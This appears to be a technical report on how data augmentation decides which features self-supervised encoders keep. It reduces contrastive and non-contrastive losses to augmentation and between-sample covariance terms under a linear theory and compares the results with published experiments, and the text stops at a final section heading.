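# How data augmentation decides which features a self-supervised encoder keeps: covariance objectives and their linear theory

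## Views of an input and the two covariances they create

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data, using tasks constructed from the data alone. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim et al., 2023) describes several such tasks for images: filling in masked patches, predicting the angle of a rotated picture, and giving similar outputs to two altered copies of the same picture. Joint-embedding methods rely on the last of these. The trained network is then used for other work, for instance in medicine, where labels are expensive. How well it performs there depends on which features of the input its outputs still carry, which depends heavily on the choice of alterations.

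### Encoders, views and probes

An input is a vector. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, is a list of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the input into another vector. An augmentation randomly alters a copy of the input to produce a view, and two views of the same input form a positive pair. SimCLR, a widely used method, produces views by random cropping, resizing, blurring and colour jitter (random shifts in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue).

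Self-supervised learning replaces the labels used in supervised learning with a record of which inputs belong together, as described in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022). With augmentation, that record relies on a human judgement that, for example, a blurred crop of a dog is still a picture of the same dog.

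Training adjusts the encoder to lower a number called the loss, which is computed from a vector called the embedding. In SimCLR and many related methods, the embedding is the output of a second small network, the projector, applied to the encoder output. Practitioners usually discard the projector after training and use the encoder output for later tasks. Much of the linear theory has no projector, so the embedding and the encoder output are the same.

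Researchers test what an encoder's outputs contain with a linear probe: they freeze the encoder and use labels to train a classifier that computes only weighted sums of its outputs. High accuracy means that the information is present in an easily readable form. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained two probes on the same features, one to classify the object into one of 100 classes and one to identify which of four orientations the picture had. With an ordinary set of augmentations, the orientation probe reached 61.1% accuracy. Adding random rotation to the augmentations lowered this to 43.3%, while the object probe's accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%. Training the encoder to match rotated copies had removed much of the information about rotation and kept most of the rest.

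The loss needs more than a matching term, though. An encoder that returns the same vector for every input matches all positive pairs perfectly, but its outputs are useless. This failure is called complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, which is milder, the outputs lose only some of their dimensions. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a review of methods for finding what two sets of measurements share, describes the usual remedy, which is a loss with one term that rewards agreement between the two encodings and a second that prevents them from agreeing on a constant. Methods build the second term in quite different ways, but for a linear encoder, most of the difference is in how they combine the same two matrices.

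### Covariance in two dimensions

A picture with only two neighbouring pixels is a point in the plane, with the left pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the right pixel's on the vertical axis. Subtracting each pixel's average brightness across many such pictures centres the cloud of points on the origin. Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so the cloud is an ellipse that leans along the diagonal.

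The variance of a pixel is the average of its squared value. The covariance of two pixels is the average of their product, which is positive when they rise and fall together. The covariance matrix is the square table of these numbers. If both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4, its rows are (5, 4) and (4, 5).

This table, the covariance matrix M, also gives the variance in every other direction. For an arrow u of length 1, the position of a point x along u is the dot product of the two, and the variance of those positions is uᵀMu, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The variance is 9 along the diagonal and 1 at right angles to it. These two directions are the long and short axes of the ellipse. Multiplying an arrow by M scales it by 9 if it lies along the long axis and by 1 if it lies along the short axis, without changing its direction. Directions that M leaves unchanged are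 its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. Positions along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated, so the variation can be described separately along each axis.

The spectrum of an encoder is the list of eigenvalues of the covariance of its outputs or embeddings, largest first. A zero eigenvalue means that the outputs don't vary in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector.

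### Two sources of variation

Now augment the pictures. Every point on the sheet becomes a small cloud of its own, the cloud of its possible views. Call the centre of that small cloud m (the average view of the input) and write a single view as v = m + e, where e is the deviation that this particular draw of the augmentation produced. Three covariance matrices describe the result, with E standing for the average over inputs and over random draws:

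- the between-sample covariance, B = E[mmᵀ], describes how the centres spread across the sheet;
- the augmentation covariance, A = E[eeᵀ], describes the small cloud around a centre, averaged over inputs;
- the total covariance, T = E[vvᵀ], describes all the views thrown together.

A matrix such as eeᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries of e, so its average is a covariance matrix like the one above.

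The three satisfy T = A + B, and the proof takes a few lines. Multiply out one view:

vvᵀ = mmᵀ + meᵀ + emᵀ + eeᵀ

When we average over the views of a single input, the centre m stays fixed and e averages to zero by the definition of a centre, so the two middle terms vanish. When we then average over inputs, the first term becomes B and the last becomes A.

The papers use different letters from this report. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses Σ for A, G for B and S for T, and proves the same decomposition as Σ = S − G. It does not subtract the overall mean, so its G and S are covariances only when the data have mean zero. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues, 2022) uses C for A, A₀ for B and Σ for T, so Σ stands for different matrices in the two papers.

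We can estimate B without knowing the centres. If v = m + e and v′ = m + e′ are two independent views of the same input, the average of vv′ᵀ is also B, because the two deviations are uncorrelated. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins and colleagues, 2023) uses a symmetrized version of this average over a finite set of positive pairs, called Γ. Γ equals B in expectation, but in a finite sample it can have negative eigenvalues, which B never has.

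The same calculation gives a useful number for each direction. Let a, b and t be the variances that A, B and T have along it. Two views of one input have covariance b there and each has variance t, so the correlation between them is

r = b/t = b/(a + b).

This view correlation is 1 where augmentation changes nothing and close to 0 where augmentation swamps the differences between inputs.

### The cost of matching

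A linear encoder is a matrix W with rows w₁, …, wₖ. Each output is a weighted sum of the input's entries, with the weights given by one row of W. We want to know how far apart such an encoder places the two views of a positive pair.

The difference between the views is v − v′ = e − e′. The centre has cancelled. Output number j therefore differs by wⱼᵀ(e − e′), and squaring and averaging this gives wⱼᵀAwⱼ from e, the same again from e′, and zero from the cross term, since the draws are independent. That is 2wⱼᵀAwⱼ. The quantities wⱼᵀAwⱼ are the diagonal entries of the matrix WAWᵀ, and the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is its trace, Tr. Adding up over all the outputs:

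E‖Wv − Wv′‖² = 2 Tr(WAWᵀ).

Van Assel et al. and Ziyin et al. both build on this identity, with a factor of one half in front of the distance. B does not appear in it, so the matching term does not depend on how inputs differ from one another. Setting W to zero minimises the term, which is complete collapse again. Shrinking every weight to a tenth of its value also cuts the distance to a hundredth without changing the information in the outputs.

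When the loss compares views of unrelated inputs, it also depends on the differences between those inputs, because their centres no longer cancel. The mean squared distance between the encoded views is then 2 Tr(WAWᵀ) + 2 Tr(WBWᵀ), or 2 Tr(WTWᵀ), as Ziyin and colleagues also derive. This is 2 Tr(WBWᵀ) more than the mean squared distance between two encoded views of the same input.

*λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also uses the picture of image centres with a cloud of augmentations around each, and calls the spread of the cloud its "thickness". The paper shows that, after a rescaling that gives the centres variance 1 in every direction, the thickness along a direction sets an upper limit on the error in estimating an image's centre from a single view.

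### Four directions

A small invented dataset makes it easier to see what these quantities do. Suppose that pictures vary along four independent directions, and that A and B share them as eigenvectors. (When the eigenvectors differ, augmentation can also rotate the directions that the encoder learns.)

| Direction | b (between inputs) | a (augmentation) | t (total) | r (view correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
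| Shape | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Background | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Colour | 6 | 18 | 24 | 0.25 |
| Fine detail | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

An encoder that copies all four numbers places positive pairs at a mean squared distance of 2 × (1 + 1 + 18 + 0.4) = 40.8, of which colour contributes 36. Among encoders that copy a single direction, the one that copies fine detail has the smallest distance, 0.8, but only because fine detail hardly varies. Relative to its own variance, fine detail is less stable than shape or background. If each direction is rescaled to variance 1, the distance becomes 2(1 − r), which is smallest for background. Colour ranks first by total variance, second by b and last by r.

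The table doesn't show whether a direction is worth keeping, because that depends on the task. For recognising objects, shape and fine detail are useful, and background is a nuisance direction, meaning one irrelevant to the task. Background has the highest r because the usual augmentations treat a picture as a whole, as Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) point out in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*. They added augmentations that alter the background separately, for instance by pasting in the background of another picture, which raises the value of a for background. They gained about one to two percentage points on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

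In the example, colour is useless for recognising objects but necessary for telling flowers apart, and experiments give this split some support. In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) trained encoders with and without colour augmentation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of everyday things. Removing the colour augmentation lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 59.93% to 41.93% and raised it on a set of 102 flower species from 30.00% to 36.47%. Nearly all of this change came from the random conversion to greyscale. Removing only that step gave 41.96% and 36.96%.

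The strength of the augmentation also affects what the encoder keeps. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* that with stronger jitter, the encoder output held less information about a picture's colours, and accuracy on flowers also fell. In the table, lowering a for colour from 18 to 2 would raise its r from 0.25 to 0.75.

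The claim that colour matters for flowers is a fair simplification for the example, but a poor guide to how much jitter to use. With larger pictures and encoders trained on ImageNet, Zini and colleagues got 93.16% on the same flowers with ordinary jitter and 90.29% with a gentler version that imitates changes of lighting, presumably because shape and texture suffice at that resolution. Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026) report something similar for 4,271 plant species in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*. Their best recipe for small encoders kept colour jitter and scored 10.35%. Adding greyscale lowered the score to 9.83%, and adding blur, which destroys fine detail such as leaf veins, lowered it to 8.76%.

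### Limits of the linear model

A linear encoder on raw pixels is weak because it has a restriction that deep networks don't. A weighted sum that responds to a whisker in one corner of an image will not respond to the same whisker in another corner unless the weights are equal everywhere, in which case it measures little more than average brightness.

Much of the theory treats a view as the input plus independent noise, which makes B the covariance of the original data. Few real augmentations work like that. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) models a change of brightness as multiplying pixel values, so the views of a bright picture vary more than those of a dark one, and A contains only the average of this variation. An augmentation that turns pictures grey half of the time halves the colour in the average view, so b for colour falls to a quarter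 of the original variance, while a rises from zero to the same value. Cropping differs most from added noise. The average of many crops is blurred, so on raw pixels almost all sharp structure ends up in A. A theory can't treat cropping as a minor detail, either. The same paper cites a probe accuracy of 56.3% for colour distortion together with cropping, against 18.8% for colour distortion alone.

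The algebra above still holds in all these cases, because neither T = A + B nor the distance identity assumes additive noise. Both also hold if the "input" is a vector of features computed by the earlier layers of a deep network and W is the last layer. (The matrix C of Ziyin and colleagues can have negative eigenvalues when these features are nonlinear, because they subtract the covariance of the unaltered inputs' features rather than that of the average features.) The main difficulty with a deep network is that training also changes the earlier layers, and therefore A and B.

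Researchers study the linear case mainly because they can solve it. Balestriero and LeCun, and Van Assel and colleagues, derive the best linear encoder exactly, which nobody can do for a deep network in general. The linear case is also relevant to deep networks because a neural network's training dynamics become linear in its parameters in the limit of infinite width. Simon and colleagues use this to extend their linear solution to infinitely wide networks. In their solution, the encoder learns one direction at a time, in separate steps. They observed qualitatively similar steps in ordinary deep networks under three different losses, most clearly when training started from very small weights.

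## How contrastive and non-contrastive losses reduce to covariance terms

The matching term 2 Tr(WAWᵀ) is smallest when W is zero, so every joint-embedding loss adds a term that rewards spreading the embeddings out. Contrastive losses push apart the embeddings of unrelated inputs. Non-contrastive losses such as Barlow Twins and VICReg instead control statistics of the batch, the set of inputs processed together in one training step. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025) trace both kinds of loss to a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much one view reveals about the other. The bound is the average score of positive pairs minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score of unrelated pairs, where a score can be any measure of similarity. SimCLR estimates both terms directly. They argue that the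 batch statistics in Barlow Twins and VICReg approximate the second term.

With a linear encoder, both halves turn into expressions in A, B and T. Let the data have mean zero, let v and v′ be a positive pair, and let u be a view of an unrelated input. Call their embeddings z, z′ and y. Three averages do nearly all the work:

E[zz′ᵀ] = WBWᵀ, E[zzᵀ] = WTWᵀ, E[zyᵀ] = 0.

The middle one is the covariance of the embeddings, and Q is a convenient short name for it.

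### InfoNCE and SimCLR

InfoNCE measures how well the embeddings pick out a view's true partner from among n views of other inputs, called negatives. With d = ½‖z − z′‖² for the positive pair and dᵢ = ½‖z − yᵢ‖² for negative number i, the loss is

L = E[ −log( e^(−d) / (e^(−d) + e^(−d₁) + … + e^(−dₙ)) ) ].

Splitting the logarithm gives

L = E[d] + E[ log( e^(−d) + e^(−d₁) + … + e^(−dₙ) ) ].

The term E[d] pulls views together. The logarithm falls as the negatives move away, so it keeps the embeddings spread.

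SimCLR first rescales every embedding to length 1 and then compares dot products, divided by a constant τ called the temperature:

L = E[ −log( e^(z·z′/τ) / (e^(z·z′/τ) + e^(z·y₁/τ) + … + e^(z·yₙ/τ)) ) ].

When embeddings have length 1, d equals 1 − z·z′, so this loss is InfoNCE with the same pulling and spreading terms and every distance divided by τ. A linear encoder cannot give every input an embedding of length 1, so Ziyin and colleagues model the rescaling with the penalty (Tr(WTWᵀ) − c)², which pushes the average squared length toward c and depends on the data only through T.

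Papers differ on whether the denominator includes the positive pair. Dai, Li and Schuurmans (2026), in *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning*, include it, as above, while the SimCLR variant of Ziyin and colleagues leaves it out. A weight α on the positive pair's term in the denominator covers both cases, with α = 1 to include the term and α = 0 to leave it out.

Now let W be small. Then e^(−d) is close to 1 − d, and the logarithm is close to a constant minus the weighted average of the distances. The identities from the previous section give E[d] = Tr(WAWᵀ) and E[dᵢ] = Tr(WTWᵀ), so to second order in W

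L ≈ constant + Tr(WAWᵀ) − [α Tr(WAWᵀ) + n Tr(WTWᵀ)] / (α + n).

Substituting A + B for T puts α + n copies of Tr(WAWᵀ) in the bracket, which exactly cancel the copy in front. This leaves −n/(n + α) · Tr(WBWᵀ), or −Tr(WBWᵀ) when there are many negatives. Ziyin and colleagues derived this result for InfoNCE. The A terms cancel because augmentation noise adds the same average amount to every distance, for negatives and positives alike, and adding a constant to all the distances leaves the ratio inside the logarithm unchanged.

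The same argument applies for every α, but its result differs from the paper's when α is below 1. Ziyin and colleagues include an extra term there, (1 − α) Tr(WAWᵀ) divided by the size of the dataset, and infer from it that SimCLR can lose directions. With one negative and α = 0, however, the loss is d − d₁, and its average is −Tr(WBWᵀ), which has no augmentation term. The extra term appears if one divides by the size of the dataset when the weights in the denominator sum to slightly less than that. Ziyin and colleagues also report a simulation with α = 0.1 in which directions vanished close to the predicted dataset size, and that result needs another explanation.

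In the four-direction example, an encoder that copies one direction with a small weight w has a loss of about −w²b, where b is 9 for background, 6 for colour, 4 for shape and 0.6 for fine detail. Making the colour jitter ten times stronger does not change b for colour if the average view stays the same.

Augmentation comes back in at the next order. If the views are Gaussian and the negatives very many, the average has a closed form, up to a constant:

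L = Tr(WAWᵀ) − ½ log det(I + Q) − ½ Tr(Q(I + Q)⁻¹).

For W of any size, the pull depends only on A and the spread only on T. Expanding the loss for small W gives −Tr(WBWᵀ) + ¾ Tr(Q²). Ziyin and colleagues have a coefficient of 1 instead of ¾, which is correct if one takes the logarithm once over all unrelated pairs, as in the mutual-information bound. InfoNCE takes the logarithm separately for each view. The difference in coefficient affects only the overall scale of the best encoder.

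### The spectral contrastive loss and a disagreement

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proposed a loss with no exponentials. They derived it from a graph that links inputs with overlapping augmentations. Up to a constant, it is

L = −2 E[z·z′] + E[(z·y)²].

The first term pulls views together, by rewarding positive pairs for a large dot product. The second keeps embeddings spread, by penalising unrelated embeddings that are anything other than perpendicular. For a linear encoder, E[z·z′] is the trace of WBWᵀ. Since z and y are independent with the same covariance, E[(z·y)²] = Tr(Q²), whether or not the data are Gaussian. Hence

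L = −2 Tr(WBWᵀ) + Tr((WTWᵀ)²).

Ziyin and colleagues give a different second-order term for this loss, −2 Tr(WAWᵀ), where A is the augmentation covariance. For Barlow Twins they give −2 Tr(WTWᵀ), where T is the total covariance. Simon and colleagues, who include Ziyin, use the cross-covariance of positive pairs, whose expectation is B, in their version of Barlow Twins.

Direct calculation supports the later paper. As the previous section showed, the average of vv′ᵀ is B, because the deviations e and e′ of two independent draws are uncorrelated. The average would be T if both views came from the same draw, so that e = e′, but no choice of draws gives A alone. With no augmentation, A is zero, and the printed formula would leave only the penalty Tr(Q²), which W = 0 minimises. The actual loss would also contain −2E‖z‖², which decreases as the encoder's outputs grow.

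The paper's appendix derives neither term. It proves the Gaussian form of the fourth-order term and the results that follow from a general second-order matrix, and these still hold after the correction, with B inserted. Ziyin and colleagues also trained small networks on versions of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, in which some classes had far fewer pictures than others. The spectral contrastive loss handled this imbalance better than SimCLR. They attributed this to its features spreading along A, which does not depend on how common each class is. The experimental result still stands, but this explanation fails because, with B in place of A, the two losses have the same second-order term up to a factor of 2.

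### Barlow Twins

Barlow Twins computes a table of correlations C between the outputs for one view and the outputs for the other. Entry Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across the batch, of output i for v with output j for v′. The loss is

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

The diagonal part pulls views together, because it is zero only if each output matches perfectly across the pair. The off-diagonal part stops different outputs from duplicating one another. Standardising every output to variance 1 before computing C also helps keep the outputs spread out, because shrinking an output then cannot reduce the diagonal part.

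With a linear encoder whose rows are w₁, …, wₖ,

Cᵢⱼ = wᵢᵀBwⱼ / √(wᵢᵀTwᵢ · wⱼᵀTwⱼ).

The diagonal entry Cᵢᵢ is the view correlation r of the direction that output i measures. An output that copies colour adds (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56 to the loss, and one that copies background adds 0.01. Multiplying a row of W by a constant doesn't change the loss, so the loss has no small-W expansion, and the disagreement above can only be about a version without standardisation.

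Simon and colleagues study such a version. They drop the standardisation, set λ to 1 and average the two orders of each pair, which gives

L = ‖WBWᵀ − I‖² = −2 Tr(WBWᵀ) + Tr((WBWᵀ)²) + k,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix and k is the number of outputs. In this form A has gone altogether. Colour can reach zero loss just as background can, with w² = 1/6 in place of 1/9. Dai and colleagues make a related point: unless one also fixes the covariance of the outputs, rescaling removes the differences between directions, and the loss no longer singles out the ones on which views agree best. Their remedy is to whiten the outputs, which means making them uncorrelated with variance 1. Ordinary Barlow Twins goes only part of the way, since it fixes each variance and leaves the correlations to the off-diagonal penalty. The simplified loss is therefore a good model of how the encoder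 changes during training but a poor guide to the effect of stronger augmentation.

### VICReg

VICReg has three terms, and its name (variance-invariance-covariance regularization) lists them. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) writes the loss as

L = λ₁ s + λ₂ [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + λ₃ [c(Z) + c(Z′)],

where Z and Z′ hold the embeddings of the two views of a batch. The invariance term s is the mean squared distance between positive pairs. The other two are

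v = (1/k) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Varⱼ + ε)) and c = (1/k) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov²ᵢⱼ.

The variance term v is a hinge loss that penalises an output when its standard deviation is below 1 and is zero otherwise. Here ε is a small constant. The covariance term c penalises outputs that vary together. Implementations scale the terms differently, so loss weights from one paper can rarely be reused in another.

For a linear encoder, s = 2 Tr(WAWᵀ), Varⱼ = wⱼᵀTwⱼ and Covᵢⱼ = wᵢᵀTwⱼ. As in InfoNCE, the part of the loss that pulls views together depends on A, and the part that spreads embeddings out depends on T.

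The square root in the hinge affects whether training starts. The VICReg paper argued that a hinge on the variance would fail because its gradient fades as the embeddings shrink. Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, tested this by training the same network on CIFAR-10 with each hinge and changing the weight μ of the variance term. At the default weight of 1, both hinges reached about 89.5% probe accuracy. As μ was lowered, the variance hinge collapsed between 0.4 and 0.35, while the standard-deviation hinge collapsed only between 0.01 and 0.003.

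The linear forms account for this gap quite well. Near W = 0, the invariance term adds 2wᵀAw to the loss for each output, and the variance hinge, applied to both views, subtracts 2μwᵀTw. A direction can therefore grow only if μt exceeds a, that is, if μ > 1 − r. The standard-deviation hinge multiplies the subtracted term by 1/(2√ε), which is 50 at Dizayee's setting of ε = 0.0001. Its threshold should therefore be 50 times lower, between 0.007 and 0.008, which is inside the observed range. When Dizayee raised ε to 0.01, the factor fell to 5 and the predicted threshold rose to between 0.07 and 0.08. Training collapsed at μ = 0.05 but not at 0.1. The linear last layer seems to explain most of what happens, though the evidence comes from one network on small pictures, with a single run for the last check.

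A variant of VICReg from Balestriero and LeCun's 2022 paper replaces the hinge and the covariance term with a single penalty on the distance of the embedding covariance from the identity. With the matching term as a plain distance and both weights equal to 1, it is the spectral contrastive loss under another name:

E‖z − z′‖² + ‖E[zzᵀ] − I‖² = −2 E[z·z′] + E[(z·y)²] + k.

Expanding both squares on the left verifies this, because the 2E‖z‖² from the distance cancels the −2E‖z‖² from the penalty. This also holds for nonlinear encoders.

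The losses differ more in form than in how they rank directions. The table gives each loss for an encoder whose single output is the example's component along one direction, rescaled to variance 1. At that scale VICReg's hinge is zero apart from ε, and with only one output there are no off-diagonal entries.

| Loss | Value at variance 1 | Shape | Background | Colour | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
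| InfoNCE (Gaussian, many negatives) | (1 − r) − 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.50 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Spectral contrastive | 1 − 2r | −0.60 | −0.80 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Barlow Twins | (1 − r)² | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| VICReg (invariance weight 1) | 2(1 − r) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.80 |

Every row ranks the directions by r, with background first and colour last. Near W = 0, however, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss rank them by b, which puts colour second.

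### Comparing samples and comparing dimensions

The equation E[(z·y)²] = Tr(Q²) links contrastive and non-contrastive methods. The left side compares the embeddings of different inputs, and the right side sums the squared covariances between all pairs of outputs. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove the finite-batch version in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*.

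Put the N embeddings of a batch side by side as the columns of a matrix K, which then has one row per output. The entries of KᵀK are dot products between samples, and the entries of KKᵀ are dot products between outputs. Let L_c be the sum of squares of the off-diagonal entries of KᵀK, and L_nc the same for KKᵀ. A contrastive method penalises something like L_c, and a covariance-based method something like L_nc. The theorem is

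L_nc + Σ‖row‖⁴ = L_c + Σ‖column‖⁴.

KᵀK and KKᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the sums of their squared entries are equal. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of K's columns in KᵀK and of its rows in KKᵀ. Separating the squared diagonal entries from the rest of each sum proves the theorem.

Suppose a batch contains the three two-output embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two outputs have a dot product of zero across the batch, so L_nc = 0. The first and third embeddings are identical, so L_c = 2. The rows have squared lengths 2 and 1, which contribute 2² + 1² = 5, and the three columns contribute 1 each. Both sides of the identity equal 5, because L_nc + 5 = 0 + 5 and L_c + 3 = 2 + 3.

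If every row and every column had length 1, the two criteria would differ by the constant N − k, so minimising one would minimise the other. Real methods fix only one set of lengths. SimCLR fixes the length of each embedding, while Barlow Twins and VICReg control the variance of each output. The gap between the criteria then depends on the encoder, but it is bounded. When embeddings have length 1, Σ‖row‖⁴ lies between N²/k and N², and Garrido and colleagues found that it stays close to N²/k in trained models.

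SimCLR fits this scheme loosely. Its loss exponentiates signed similarities, whereas L_c squares them, so it pushes unrelated embeddings towards opposite directions. Garrido and colleagues show that with unlimited negatives, the dot products of unrelated pairs have mean zero and variance 1/k, so the embeddings are still nearly orthogonal when k is large. Replacing the similarities with their absolute values changed ImageNet accuracy only from 68.61% to 68.71%.

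Their main experiment changed VICReg into SimCLR in steps and measured ImageNet accuracy after 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Ordinary VICReg reached 68.13%. Putting the covariances inside an exponential gave 68.00%. Transposing the embedding matrix, so that the method compares samples instead of outputs, gave 67.92%. SimCLR with its original settings reached only 66.33%, which the theory did not predict. A larger projector and a careful search over temperature and learning rate raised it to 68.6%. Part of the shortfall came from a bug in popular implementations of SimCLR, which divided the gradients by the number of processors.

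This is good evidence that the choice between samples and dimensions matters little for accuracy on ImageNet. It is weaker evidence that the encoders keep the same features, since two encoders can classify equally well using different information. However, Garrido and colleagues also report that features correlate strongly between methods.

### Why small batches bias some losses

All the formulas in A, B and T use averages over the whole distribution, but training uses batches. For some losses, the batch estimate is biased, and averaging over more batches doesn't remove the bias. Dai and colleagues argue that this bias, rather than whether a method is contrastive or non-contrastive, determines which methods need large batches.

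The problem arises when a loss squares an average. Suppose that an output's true covariance with another is zero. In a batch of N inputs the estimate will be a little above or below zero, and its square is positive either way. For the penalty ‖E[zzᵀ] − I‖², Dai and colleagues find that the expected batch value is the true value plus

(1/N) Σᵢⱼ Var(zᵢzⱼ).

This extra term depends on the encoder, so it also changes the expected gradient at every step. For Gaussian embeddings it equals [(Tr Q)² + Tr(Q²)]/N, and shrinking the embeddings reduces it. The effect grows with the number of outputs relative to the batch size. If the k outputs are uncorrelated and each has variance q, the penalty alone is lowest at q = 1/(1 + (k + 1)/N) instead of 1. With a batch of 256, this value is about 0.94 for 15 outputs and 0.5 for 255.

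The cure is to leave out products of a sample with itself. Expanding the penalty gives E[(z·y)²] − 2E‖z‖² + k, with z and y independent, and one can estimate the first part without bias by averaging over distinct pairs in the batch:

1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ (zᵢ·zⱼ)².

The correction works for any batch of two or more. Estimates of the spectral contrastive loss already use the same method, so that loss does not have the problem. According to Dai and colleagues, nobody had used the correction in VICReg before.

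It corrects only the squared variant, though. Original VICReg takes the square root of an estimated variance and then applies a hinge, and both steps introduce their own bias. In Barlow Twins, the bias from squaring estimated correlations can be corrected, but the bias from dividing by standard deviations computed from the same batch cannot. For both methods, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

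Dai and colleagues show that SimCLR's loss leads to the right answer with any number of negatives if the encoder is flexible enough to represent that answer, and that more negatives only make learning more efficient. The small-W expansion is consistent with this where it applies. With α = 1, a finite n multiplies −Tr(WBWᵀ) by n/(n + 1) without changing its form.

The bias is a mathematical fact, but how much it hurts in practice is less certain. Dizayee used 1,024 outputs with batches of 256, where the Gaussian estimate predicts a severe effect, and still reached 89.5%, perhaps partly because VICReg's hinge resists the shrinkage. Garrido and colleagues attribute much of the apparent need for large batches or many outputs to poor tuning. With 256 outputs, they raised VICReg's accuracy from the 55.9% originally reported to 61.36% by tuning alone, and to 65.01% with a bigger projector.

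### Losses that match a whole distribution

Several losses from 2025 and 2026 keep the pull and replace the covariance penalty with a stricter condition. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) require embeddings to follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with variance 1 in every direction. Their argument concerns later tasks that are unknown at training time. If the embeddings have unequal variances, a probe with a penalty on its weights will do worse on at least one task than it would with equal variances of the same total. For two kinds of nonlinear probe, they prove that the isotropic Gaussian in particular minimises a measure of error. Both are worst-case results that compare embeddings already containing the same information, so they do not determine which directions an encoder should keep.

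LeJEPA's pull is the mean squared distance of an image's views from their average embedding. For V views and a linear encoder this is (1 − 1/V) Tr(WAWᵀ), up to scaling, so the pulling term is the familiar one. The new part, called SIGReg, replaces both the variance and the covariance terms of VICReg. It works in four steps:

1. Draw a set of random directions in the embedding space, new ones at each training step.
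2. Project the batch of embeddings onto each direction, which gives a list of N numbers per direction.
3. Compute the average of e^(isx) over each list, where x is a number in the list and s runs over a range of values. This function of s, the characteristic function, determines the distribution completely.
4. Compare it with e^(−s²/2), the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, and add up the squared differences.

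If a distribution's projection onto every direction is standard Gaussian, the distribution is an isotropic Gaussian, so the test becomes exact in the limit of many directions and samples. A single weight λ balances the test against the term that pulls together the embeddings of views of the same input.

Balestriero and LeCun prefer this to matching variances and covariances because no finite list of moments determines a distribution. They give the example of an X-shaped cloud whose covariance is the identity and whose two coordinates are each standard Gaussian. VICReg's penalties are zero for this cloud, but its projection onto a suitable slanted direction is not Gaussian. For a linear encoder on Gaussian data, the extra strictness has no effect, because the projection onto a unit vector p is Gaussian with variance pᵀWTWᵀp. SIGReg therefore again depends on T alone and is lowest when WTWᵀ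 = I.

SIGReg responds to variance rather than standard deviation, so its gradient weakens as the embeddings shrink, much like that of Dizayee's variance hinge. In *VISReg*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) observed this in a simulation and designed their loss to avoid it. They keep a variance term, (1 − σ)² for each output with standard deviation σ, and replace only VICReg's covariance term. The replacement is a shape term, which standardises the outputs, projects them onto random directions, sorts the projected values and compares them with the sorted values a Gaussian would give. Its gradients do not pass through the standard deviations, so the loss controls scale and shape separately. In their tests, VISReg did not match the best method on ImageNet itself but did best on images unlike the training data.

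Another criticism of SIGReg is that it can fail to detect embeddings that don't fill the space. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined them to a subspace and adjusted them to lower SIGReg. All the batches that filled only 48 dimensions passed as isotropic, as did 90% of those that filled only 32. Using more random directions did not help, because sampling noise in each projected variance limits the test, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 made the 48-dimensional batches detectable. These batches were adversarial, but the embeddings of encoders trained with LeJEPA also had an effective dimension well below the full dimension throughout training.

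Das and Chaudhari also question the target. In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. Pulling views together works against this independence, because an ambiguous image, whose views disagree, has a lower loss if its embedding is short. Their replacement, PolarReg, requires only that the lengths have the distribution they would have in a Gaussian and that the directions cover the sphere evenly. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an early version scored 81.00%, compared with 79.98% with an added penalty for dependence between length and direction, and 78.92% for SIGReg. On the full ImageNet, the final version matched LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs and finished 1.8 points higher.

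PolarReg also computes the directions from the average embedding of an image's V views, a change whose effect is visible only in the covariance account. For a linear encoder, the covariance of this average is W(B + A/V)Wᵀ. As V grows, the covariance in the part of the loss that spreads directions therefore moves from T towards B, and variation due to augmentation contributes less to the spread.

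## Which directions a linear encoder keeps, and with what variance

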